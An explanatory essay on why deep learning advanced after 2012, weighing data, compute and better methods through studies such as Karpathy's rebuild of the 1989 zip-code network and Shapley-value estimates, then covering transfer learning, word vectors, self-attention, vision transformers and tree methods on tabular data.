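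Data and hardware weren't enough either. Glorot and Bengio's five-layer sigmoid network had an endless supply of training images and still barely did better than guessing. Switching to tanh, an activation function researchers already used, removed most of the error, so overcoming this obstacle didn't require a new invention.

The claim is much more convincing for the years after 2012. The Toronto team's winning entry in 2012 had an error of 15.3 per cent, or 16.4 per cent without the extra ImageNet pictures. The 2015 winner reached 3.57 per cent using only the contest's own training images, about 1.2 million of them. Computing power also grew, and a 152-layer residual network needs about 16 times as many multiplications per image as AlexNet. But more computation alone would not have been enough, since the 34-layer plain network used twice as much as the 18-layer one and did worse.

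### What large networks use in 2026

Residual connections have lasted best. Large language models with published designs still use them in every block of the transformer, the architecture most of these models use. The models also still depend on carefully scaled starting weights, which are often made smaller in deeper networks, and their developers commonly clip gradients.

Most large language models have replaced batch normalisation with methods that use only the numbers in one representation, such as layer normalisation. A popular simplified version, RMS normalisation, divides each number by the square root of the mean square. For the representation (1, 7), the mean square is 25, so the result is (0.2, 1.4), before multiplication by trained scales. Because the calculation doesn't use other examples, it is the same in training and in use, and it works easily with texts of different lengths.

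Smoother functions such as z·σ(z), which is close to 0 for very negative totals and close to z for large positive ones, have largely replaced ReLU. Many models multiply the result by a second weighted sum of the same inputs, which acts as a gate. Convolutional networks for images still commonly use ReLU and batch normalisation.

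## How much of the progress came from data, computing power and better methods?

Datasets, computing power and methods all changed after 2012, so better results alone do not show which mattered most. Researchers have tried to separate their effects by re-running old networks with one thing changed and by fitting formulas to published results. They estimate that no single cause explains the progress, but the share of progress they attribute to each depends on which systems they compare and, at least for language models, on how much compute those systems use.

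### The 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the zip-code network that LeCun and colleagues had trained in 1989. The original digits seem to be lost, so Karpathy shrank MNIST images to 16 × 16 pixels and drew the same number of training and test digits from them. The rebuilt network misread 82 of the 2,007 test digits, against 102 for the original. Karpathy then added later methods one after another, without enlarging the network:

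| Change, kept in all later rows | Passes through the data | Test errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Softmax loss instead of squared error | 23 | 87 |
| AdamW, a newer form of gradient descent | 23 | 72 |
| Training images shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout, and ReLU instead of tanh | 80 | 32 |

The largest gain came from shifting the images, which imitates a larger training set. When Karpathy also trained on 50,000 digits instead of 7,291, the old methods made 54 errors and the modern ones 24.

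Modern methods alone therefore removed 50 errors and more data alone removed 28, but together they removed 58 rather than the sum of 78. The gains overlap because shifted images and dropout both make up for a shortage of examples, so they help less when examples are plentiful.

Karpathy did not hold compute fixed. The modern methods needed about three and a half times as many passes through the training data, and the old network on the larger dataset processed about 30 times as many training examples. Extra passes alone did little for the original network, so more compute alone does not explain the improvements, but both used it. The test set is also small, so the difference between 32 and 24 errors could be luck. Karpathy judged every change by its test errors, which makes the changes he kept look better than they are.

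### The compute needed to match AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained well-known networks on ImageNet and counted the operations each needed to reach AlexNet's top-5 accuracy, which was 79.1 per cent in their version. By 2019 the best of them, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It took 22 times fewer passes through the images and half as many operations per pass. The compute needed had halved every 16 months, on average, over seven years. Over the same period, Moore's law (a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years) would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

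Efficiency sometimes improved even when a model used more operations per image. GoogLeNet used about 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet, but it was 4.3 times more efficient overall because it needed only one-eleventh as many passes.

The figure of 44 is sensitive to small decisions. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and the figure would have been 30 if its designers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate of the newer networks more smoothly than usual, which often made them look two to four times more efficient but barely changed their final accuracy. Some of the gain comes simply from size, since shrinking a 50-layer residual network to suit the easier target made it 2.1 times more efficient.

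The estimated rate of progress depends even more on the accuracy target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimate that the compute needed for 60 per cent top-1 accuracy halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88 per cent halved every three weeks. Old networks might never reach 88 per cent with any amount of compute, so almost all of the improvement at that level counts as better methods.

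Hernandez and Brown point out that their measure also misses the progress AlexNet itself made. Including it would require estimating how much compute an older system would have needed to match AlexNet, which might be an enormous amount. They therefore suspect that the 44-fold figure greatly understates the contribution of better methods.

### Dividing the credit

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing a joint gain among its contributors, to estimate each factor's share of the progress. A saving in compute does not measure that share. In an invented example, an old network has an accuracy of 60 per cent. More compute alone would raise it to 68, a new method alone to 66, and both together to 80. If compute comes first, it adds 8 points and the method adds 12. If the method comes first, it adds 6 and compute adds 14. The Shapley value is the average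 over both orders, so compute gets 11 points and the method gets 9.

The same calculation for Karpathy's experiment gives methods 40 of the 58 errors removed and data 18.

Nobody has trained AlexNet with every combination of later methods, compute and data, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the missing accuracies. They collected over a hundred published ImageNet results and fitted a formula that predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the year. The year stands for the quality of methods. With three causes there are six possible orders, and averaging over them gave these shares of the improvement:

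| Comparison | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | same images |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| ResNet-50 to BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |

ResNet-50 is a 50-layer residual network from 2015, and BiT-L is a later Google network trained on far more images. Methods mattered most in the early years, and compute and data mattered more later.

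AlexNet and ResNet-50 trained on the same 1.2 million images, so data can't explain the difference between them in the first row. Experiments by Mishkin and colleagues with smaller training sets suggest that both networks still depended on having those images.

The decimal places suggest more precision than the method has. The formula counts anything that improved steadily over the years as a better method, whether or not it was one. It also assumes that methods improve at a constant pace, and the data are too sparse to check this. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that, overall, better methods halve the compute needed every nine months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

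### How much do more images help?

While networks and processors grew, the standard training set for images stayed at about a million pictures for years. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of a much larger set, using an internal Google collection of 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about 20 per cent of which were wrong. They pretrained a 101-layer residual network on 10, 30, 100 or 300 million of these images and then fine-tuned it to detect objects in photographs.

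The detection score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tripling of the data added about the same amount, and it was still rising at 300 million. But the gains were modest for so much data. Pretraining on all 300 million images, about 250 times as many as ImageNet provides, raised top-1 accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5 to 79.2 per cent. By comparison, Mishkin and colleagues gained 4.6 points by doubling the number of images from 600,000 to 1.2 million.

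Larger networks benefited more from the extra data. In object detection, pretraining on the 300 million images instead of ImageNet added 1.87 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. The value of data therefore depends on how much compute is available to use it.

Sun and colleagues did not completely separate the effect of data from that of compute. Each network made four passes through its images, so the one with 300 million images trained for 30 times as long as the one with 10 million. Tripling the number of training steps on the full collection raised the detection score from 35.0 to 36.8, so longer training helped even with the same images. They also think the larger set would have helped more with better training settings, since they took many of theirs from work with a million images. They could not search for better settings because a single run took two months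 on 50 GPUs.

When a dataset grows, the quality of its labels and the variety of its images can change too. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Google researchers moved from a collection of 300 million images to a newer one of nearly 3 billion. The network did better with the larger collection even before it had completed one pass through the smaller one. At that stage it would not yet have run out of new images in either collection, so the advantage must have come from something other than the number of images, such as better labels or more varied pictures.

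### When the benefit of a method grows with compute

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar approach to 231 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, methods would have become about 22,000 times more efficient over the period. However, they found that growth in compute contributed even more to the overall improvement.

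Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the inventions behind this figure. They trained small transformers, removed modern components such as newer activation functions and normalisation, and measured how much extra compute was needed to make up for each removal. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The components and the switch to transformers from the LSTM (long short-term memory, the recurrent network that was standard before 2017) together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, which exaggerates the combined effect. Published estimates for changes the team did not test, such as better data, raised the total to about 76, still nearly 300 times too small to explain the figure.

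Most of the missing gain may come from the switch to transformers, because its benefit grows with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss that small networks can achieve, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the trend continues, the factor is about 77 at 2017 compute budgets. The team extended the trend to a typical large budget of 2023 and added the effect of a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text, which also matters more at large scale. The total gain was 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a scale that counts every doubling equally.

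When a method's benefit grows with the compute budget, progress can't be cleanly divided between methods and compute, even with perfect data. Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 8 at a small budget and 350 at a large one. A laboratory that adopts the method but keeps its small budget gets only the factor of 8. The remaining factor of about 44 requires both the method and the larger budget, so any rule for dividing the credit for it, such as the Shapley value, is a convention.

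It also undermines formulas that use the year as a proxy for better methods. If budgets rise every year, a single invention from 2017 looks like a series of new ones. The measured rate of progress also depends on which older design is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large transformers of the same design, whose efficiency rises by about 63 per cent a year compared with LSTMs. Compared with ordinary transformers, which lack one component of this design, the same series is always twice as efficient, so its measured efficiency doesn't improve at all.

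*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that growing computing budgets also shaped the methods, by leading researchers to find ones suited to large budgets. If budgets had stayed fixed, researchers might have looked for better ways to use small ones, as many university groups do.

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the finding that the gap grows. The LSTM experiments stop at around 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is 1.3 × 10^22, so the team had to extend the trend by a factor of about 100,000. If the difference between the two trends changes by a quarter, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses. The team acknowledges that better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap.

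The estimated 22,000-fold gain may be too high. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, notes that developers choose how much data to use, and their choices may correlate with the quality of their methods. The fitted benefit of extra data seems to be much smaller than the benefit in controlled experiments, so the fit attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. A first correction would make the estimated pace of progress nine times slower. In its review *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research group whose members produced several of these estimates, reports error bars from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

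Part of what these studies call better methods is better data. Ho and colleagues counted the amount of text but not its quality, so their estimate for methods includes any benefit from choosing text more carefully. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two by training every combination of seven model designs and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10^19 FLOP, the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15, well below the 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

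Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Small networks like theirs may benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have less room for anything else. And many design changes save no compute at a small scale but keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that an experiment of this size can't detect.

### How fast training compute has grown

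According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is roughly a billion times Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for AlexNet, 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP.

Better chips account for only part of this growth. Chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, while the cost of training has been rising 3.5-fold a year. Companies have mostly bought more chips and run them for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs.

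Training datasets have also grown quickly, and methods have improved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that datasets grow 2.5-fold a year and that efficiency improves between twofold and sixfold a year. These rates alone don't show how much each input contributed to progress, because a tenfold increase in data may not improve results as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

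### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for the importance of compute is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems, which helps at first but then stops helping. As computation gets cheaper, he wrote, general methods that can use more of it, such as search and learning, eventually overtake those systems. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

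Progress depended on methods as well as computing power. Better methods account for almost two thirds of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and extra computation did not help the plain 34-layer network that Kaiming He and colleagues trained. The evidence is more favourable to Sutton's claim, which is about which methods win. Fisher vectors had stopped improving by 2012, and transformers pulled further ahead of LSTMs as computing budgets grew.

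The LSTM comparison tests only half of the claim, because neither network contains much human knowledge about language. Convolution is a better test because it builds in knowledge about images. Karpathy tried a tiny vision transformer, which largely lacks that knowledge, on the 1989 task and could not match the convolutional network with a similar number of weights and operations. With far more images and compute, however, vision transformers slightly outperform the convolutional network BiT-L in Erdil and Besiroglu's comparison. This is the pattern Sutton described, in which built-in knowledge is useful at small scale but less so at large scale.

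Computing power is not enough when training examples are scarce. When Zeiler and Fergus trained a network from scratch on 30 images per category, it did far worse than hand-designed features. More computation on the same images would probably not have closed that gap.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) puts more weight on luck. A research idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea that lost for decades. Backpropagation and convolutional networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were slow at the large matrix multiplications they require. Specialised chips were too expensive to develop without a mass market. Video games eventually created one for GPUs, which happened to be good at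 the same calculations. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Software mattered too, according to Hooker. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write.

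Ordinary processors were slower, but they could train networks with several layers, contrary to Hooker's claim that this was impossible. LeCun and colleagues trained such networks on workstations in 1989 and 1995 and matched the best rival methods. Karpathy's modern version of the 1989 network would have needed less than two weeks on the original machine, so better methods could have removed more than half of the network's errors without new hardware. Researchers lacked knowledge of those methods and, for harder tasks, data. AlexNet's result, for example, would not have been possible before ImageNet existed, even with GPUs.

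It is harder to say whether a rival would have won on different hardware, and Hooker admits that there is little evidence either way. The capsule network, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolution does, is one suggestive case. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other AI chips, so testing whether it works at a large scale is far more expensive.

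The efficiency studies can't settle the matter, because they count operations rather than the time or money those operations take. A transformer needs fewer operations than an LSTM to reach the same performance, whatever chip they run on. But it also suits a GPU much better, because it can process all the words of a training text at once, while an LSTM has to process them one step at a time. The transformer's advantage in time and money is therefore probably larger than its advantage in operations, and Hooker would attribute that extra advantage to hardware.

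## Why did learned representations spread to other fields, and where did they not win?

AlexNet learned its features from 1.2 million labelled photographs, and few other tasks had nearly as many labelled examples. Researchers dealt with this shortage at first by reusing ImageNet features on other tasks, and later by training on unlabelled data.

### Reusing ImageNet features

Transfer learning means training a network on one task and reusing what it learned for another. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a copy of AlexNet on ImageNet and froze its weights. They then ran the images of a new task through the network and trained only a simple classifier on the 4,096 numbers that the sixth layer produced. On Caltech-101, with 30 training images per category, the classifier was right 86.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.3 per cent for the older method, which combined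 five kinds of hand-designed features. That older method had easily outscored Zeiler and Fergus's network trained from scratch. Even with a single training image per category, the classifier using the reused features was right 33.0 per cent of the time.

The learned features also worked on tasks that ImageNet's labels did not cover. On 397 kinds of scene, such as diners and mosques, their accuracy was 40.9 per cent, against 38.0 per cent for the best earlier method. The gap was much larger when the training and test images came from different sources. A classifier trained on Amazon's product photographs and tested on webcam pictures of the same kinds of object was right 52 per cent of the time with the learned features, and 11 per cent with SURF, a hand-designed descriptor similar to SIFT.

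Donahue and colleagues released their software and trained weights, so other groups could use the features without a large dataset. Those groups did not need graphics processors either, because an ordinary eight-core computer could process about 40 images a second.

Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, tried the same approach on more tasks, using a network called OverFeat from the 2013 ImageNet contest. The scores below are out of 100, and the last column adds cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of the images:

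| Task | Best earlier method | Frozen features | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (PASCAL VOC 2007) | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| Indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Flower species | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| Clothing and other attributes of people | 69.9 | 70.8 | 73.0 |

The frozen features needed the altered copies to beat the older methods on scenes, birds and flowers, and those copies might have helped the older methods as well. But the older methods also had advantages, since the best older bird classifier relied on hand-marked body parts and the best older flower classifier first separated the flower from its background.

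Learned features had mixed results at finding other photographs of the same building. On a collection of Paris landmarks, they scored 79.5, against 78.2 for the best system based on local descriptors, but on Oxford buildings they scored 68.0 against 81.7. The Oxford buildings look more alike, and training a network to label two different churches "church" does little to preserve the details that distinguish them.

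### Which layers transfer?

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured layer by layer how well features transfer between tasks. They split ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first few layers of the network trained on A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on B. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general enough for both tasks.

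The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped as the team copied more layers, partly because later features were more specialised to the original task. But accuracy also fell when they copied layers from network B and retrained the rest on B's original data, if the cut came in the middle of the network, especially after the fourth or fifth layer. The features on either side of the cut had developed together, and the later layers could not relearn their features when trained alone. Specialisation was the main problem only in the sixth and seventh layers.

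Features transferred much better between similar tasks. Copying seven layers from a network trained on one half of ImageNet to a network for the other half lowered accuracy by 8 points when the halves were random, but by 25 points when one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones. Even in the second case, the copied features worked better than random weights, which left the network close to guessing when used in three or more layers.

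When the team fine-tuned the copied layers instead of freezing them, the new network was on average 1.6 points more accurate than one trained only on B. This was unexpected because B already had plenty of examples, about 645,000 images. Longer training did not explain the gain, since networks that started from B's own layers and trained for just as long did not improve in the same way.

### Word vectors

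Anyone could reuse the features learned from ImageNet, but people had to label the images first. Training on text can work without human labels, because a program can hide a word and use it as the correct answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

Many older language programs gave each word an arbitrary number, so "cat" was no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday". In word2vec, a method from Google, each word has a list of a few hundred numbers, called a word vector. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, described two versions. The better known, skip-gram, adjusts the vectors so that each word predicts the words near it. If v is the vector of the current word c, and each possible neighbour o has a second vector u, then

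p(o given c) = e^(u_o · v_c) / Σ e^(u_w · v_c),

where the sum covers every word w in the vocabulary. This is a softmax over as many as ten million words, which is too slow to compute at every step. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced it with an easier task, telling a real neighbour from a few words drawn at random. If "cat" occurs next to "purred" and the random word is "invoice", training increases

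log σ(u_purred · v_cat) + log σ(−u_invoice · v_cat),

where σ is the sigmoid. "Kitten" also occurs near "purred", so its vector moves in a similar direction to that of "cat". With this kind of model, one machine could train on more than 100 billion words in a day.

Simple arithmetic on the vectors can answer questions such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?" The program computes Greece − Athens + Oslo and finds the nearest word vector, which should be Norway, even though nobody programmed in the concept of a capital. The best-known example is king − man + woman, which gives queen. The arithmetic is less exact than these examples suggest, because the search excludes the words in the question.

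Word2vec has no nonlinear hidden layer, so it is not deep learning. Mikolov and colleagues chose a simpler model so that they could train it on more text. When trained on the same 320 million words, skip-gram, one of the two word2vec models, correctly answered 55 per cent of questions about meaning, compared with 23 per cent for a neural network with a hidden layer. More text helped more when the word vectors were longer. Increasing the training text from 24 million to 783 million words raised accuracy on a mixed set of questions from 13 to 23 per cent with 50 numbers per vector, and from 24 to 50 per cent with 600.

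### Predicting the next word

Word2vec has one vector per word, so "bank" has the same representation in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A language model takes the surrounding text into account. The most common kind gives a probability for every possible next word, and training treats the actual next word as the correct category. An article of 1,000 words therefore supplies about 1,000 training examples without any labelling. By contrast, ImageNet's builders had to collect several votes for every image.

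A model needs more than grammar to predict the next word well. Completing "The capital of Norway is" requires a fact, and completing "Seven plus five makes" requires some arithmetic. The features that reduce the loss on this one task are also useful for many others.

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained a network on unlabelled text by having it fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. For each new task, they added one output layer and fine-tuned the network, which gave the best results at the time on eleven language tasks. Such tasks had often needed their own architectures before then.

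*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that predicted the next word. It could take on a new task without an extra layer or any change to its weights. For example, a user could write a few English words with their French translations, then one more English word, and GPT-3 would continue the text with the French translation. On some tasks it came close to the best fine-tuned systems, but on others it still did badly.

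### Self-attention

BERT and GPT-3 both use the transformer, an architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a 50-word sentence passes through about 50 steps before it reaches the last word. The transformer's self-attention connects every pair of words in a single step.

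Each word enters the layer as a list of numbers. Three sets of trained weights turn this list into three others, called the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key determines how much of the second word's value goes into the first word's new representation. For all the words together,

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the words' queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in a key.

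Take the three words "river bank flooded" and work out the new representation of "bank". Suppose its query is (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys have four entries, so √d is 2:

| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Share after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (3, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |
| flooded | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 0) |

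The softmax raises e to the powers 2, 0 and 1, which gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, and divides each by their sum, 11.11. The result for "bank" is

0.67 × (3, 0) + 0.09 × (1, 1) + 0.24 × (2, 0) = (2.58, 0.09).

If the first number represents water and the second represents money, the value of "bank" alone, (1, 1), is ambiguous. The neighbouring words have resolved that ambiguity. In a real network, training sets all these numbers, and nobody decides what they represent.

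Dividing the scores by √d keeps the softmax from saturating. If the entries of the queries and keys vary independently with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. Without the division, typical scores for vectors with 64 entries would be around 8 or −8, and one word would usually get nearly all the attention weight. The softmax is almost flat there, so the gradients would be tiny.

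Each layer of Vaswani and colleagues' transformer ran eight of these calculations, called heads, side by side, because a single weighted average blurs different kinds of information together. A small two-layer network then processes each word separately, and residual connections add the input of each of these two steps to its output. Attention ignores word order, so each word would have the same representation in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". The designers therefore added a list of numbers for each position to the list for the word there. In a model that predicts the next word, the program also sets the scores of all later words to minus infinity, which makes their shares 0. One pass through a text can then train the predictions at every position.

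The largest of the 2017 transformers scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a group of convolutional networks that took more than three times as much compute to train. The transformer's advantage over older language networks grows with the computing budget, as the comparison with LSTMs showed. Its main drawback is the number of word pairs it has to compare, which is a million for a text of 1,000 words and 100 million for one of 10,000.

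Very little in this design is specific to language, so it works on anything that a program can split into a list of pieces. A convolutional filter's weights for neighbouring positions are the same for every input, whereas attention computes its weights from the input. As *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) notes, attention can reproduce convolution as a special case, so training can find that pattern if it suits the data.

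### Do transformers beat convolution on images?

In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues applied an almost unmodified transformer to photographs. They cut each 224 × 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and treated each patch as a word. This left about 38,000 pairs of patches for attention to compare. Comparing single pixels would have meant about 2.5 billion pairs, which would take far too much computation. The network started with no information about which patches were neighbours.

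After pretraining on collections of different sizes and fine-tuning on ImageNet, two of these vision transformers had the following top-1 accuracy:

| Images for pretraining | 86 million weights | 307 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 77.9% | 76.5% |
| 14 million | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| 303 million | 84.2% | 87.1% |

When trained on the smallest collection, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and residual networks beat both. On the larger collections, the transformers overtook the residual networks. With 303 million images, they reached the same accuracy as residual networks with a quarter to half the compute. The transformers also learned part of what convolution builds in. Neighbouring patches ended up with similar position numbers, and some heads in the early layers took information only from nearby patches.

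At this stage, pretraining on images still worked better with labels. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained the smaller network without labels, by having it predict the colours of hidden patches, it reached 79.9 per cent on ImageNet. This was 2 points better than training from scratch but 4 points worse than pretraining with labels.

Convolutional networks appear to match vision transformers even when data are plentiful, although many researchers concluded that they could not. Smith, Brock and colleagues objected in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) that the usual comparisons set new transformers against old residual networks. They pretrained a more recent convolutional design on about 4 billion images, and it reached 90.4 per cent on ImageNet. Published vision transformers with similar computing budgets had scored between 90.2 and 90.3 per cent. The comparison is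 not perfectly controlled, because Smith and colleagues had tuned their network for the chips on which they measured the budgets. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had also found that a purely convolutional network could compete once it incorporated a decade of small improvements.

Their result weakens the case for vision transformers as an example of Sutton's bitter lesson. Convolution's built-in assumptions stopped being an advantage as data grew, but did not become a handicap. The more lasting reason to prefer transformers may be that developers can use nearly the same components for images and text.

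### Games and protein structures

In 2015 DeepMind published DQN, a convolutional network that learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. It estimated the future score for each joystick action, and training moved each estimate towards the points just won plus the highest estimate for the next screen. DeepMind trained a separate network for each of 49 games, using the same design and settings. People still chose how to shrink the screen and limit the size of the rewards. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, used more human knowledge. It learned first from expert games, took in hand-designed features of the board, such as how many moves would capture a group of stones, and combined its networks with a search through possible moves. A year later, AlphaGo Zero beat the 2016 version 100–0 without the expert games or the hand-designed features. It still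 used search, the rules of Go and the board's symmetries.

Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence had been an open problem for about fifty years when DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the field's main contest in 2020. Its typical error along the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, compared with nearly 3 for the next best entry. The network learned from some 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, but it also relied on a good deal of biology and geometry. A conventional search program first collected related proteins from other species, because amino acids that change together during evolution often touch. The network updated distances between amino acids in groups of three, because the distance from A to C cannot exceed the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. AlphaFold 3 removed some of the built-in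 geometry in 2024 but still used related proteins.

### Why tables were different

Methods based on decision trees continued to outperform neural networks on data in tables, such as loan applications or patient records, for about a decade after AlexNet. A decision tree applies a series of tests to single columns, such as whether income is above 30,000, and gives a prediction at the end of each path. Gradient boosting adds up the predictions of many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the previous ones.

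Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, compared three tree methods with four neural networks on 45 datasets, with at most 10,000 training rows in the main tests. They tried about 400 settings of each method on every dataset. The tree methods did better however many settings were allowed, so a lack of tuning does not explain the result. Most of the gap remained when the researchers used only numerical columns, so the often-blamed columns of categories, such as job titles, are not the main cause.

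The researchers altered the data to find out what caused the gap between trees and neural networks. Smoothing the training targets, so that similar rows had similar answers, made the trees less accurate but barely affected the networks. The networks had evidently not been learning the irregular patterns that smoothing removed. Trees fit these patterns easily because their predictions jump at thresholds, as many rules about income or age do.

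Useless columns were another cause. The less important half of the columns contributed almost nothing to the accuracy of boosted trees, and removing such columns brought ordinary networks closer to the trees. Adding columns of random numbers widened the gap again.

The most revealing test was to rotate the data, which replaces the columns with mixtures of them. Age and weight, for example, might become

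a = 0.8 · age + 0.6 · weight and b = −0.6 · age + 0.8 · weight.

Rotating the data loses no information, but it turns a simple question such as "Is age above 65?" into "Is 0.8a − 0.6b above 65?", where a and b are columns of the rotated data. A tree that tests one column at a time can only approximate this with many questions. The rotation makes no difference to an ordinary network, whose first layer computes weighted sums anyway, and the networks beat the trees on randomly rotated data.

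Learned representations probably had less to offer for tabular data because the columns of a table are already features that people designed, often with care. In an image, a single pixel means almost nothing, so a network has to build useful features out of thousands of them. Given a table, an ordinary network starts by mixing the existing features together. *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* (2025), a survey, also reports that tree-based models handle missing values and noise better than networks do and usually train faster.

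Learned features were also harder to reuse across tables of data. Edges look much the same in different collections of photographs, so features learned from one collection can help with another, but the columns in a hospital's records usually measure different things from those in a bank's.

### Pretrained networks for tables

TabPFN, whose second version appeared in 2025, gets around this by learning a general procedure for making predictions from tables. Its developers pretrained a transformer on millions of artificial tables, each generated by a different random rule, with some of the answers hidden. A user gives it the labelled rows of a real table and the rows to predict, and it fills in the missing answers in one pass. Its weights stay fixed, as GPT-3's do when a user supplies examples of a new task.

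*TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by TabPFN's developers, says that the model's second version handled tables of up to 10,000 rows and was the first pretrained network to beat tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. *TabArena* (2025), which compared 16 models on 51 datasets, found that neural networks matched or beat boosted trees on small and medium-sized tables. Some of those networks were trained from scratch on each table, so the gains did not come from pretraining alone. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) already calls the contest between networks and trees a debate of the past, at least for tables of this size.

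The newest version, TabPFN-3, also does well outside general benchmarks. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), it beat CatBoost, the study's strongest boosted-tree method, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers would default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much lenders would lose.

Medical data give a more mixed picture. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) includes these scores for TabPFN-3 and XGBoost, a widely used boosted-tree program:

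| Dataset | XGBoost | TabPFN-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.828 | 0.842 |
| Heart disease | 0.885 | 0.901 |
| MIMIC (intensive care) | 0.819 | 0.792 |
| eICU (intensive care) | 0.792 | 0.759 |

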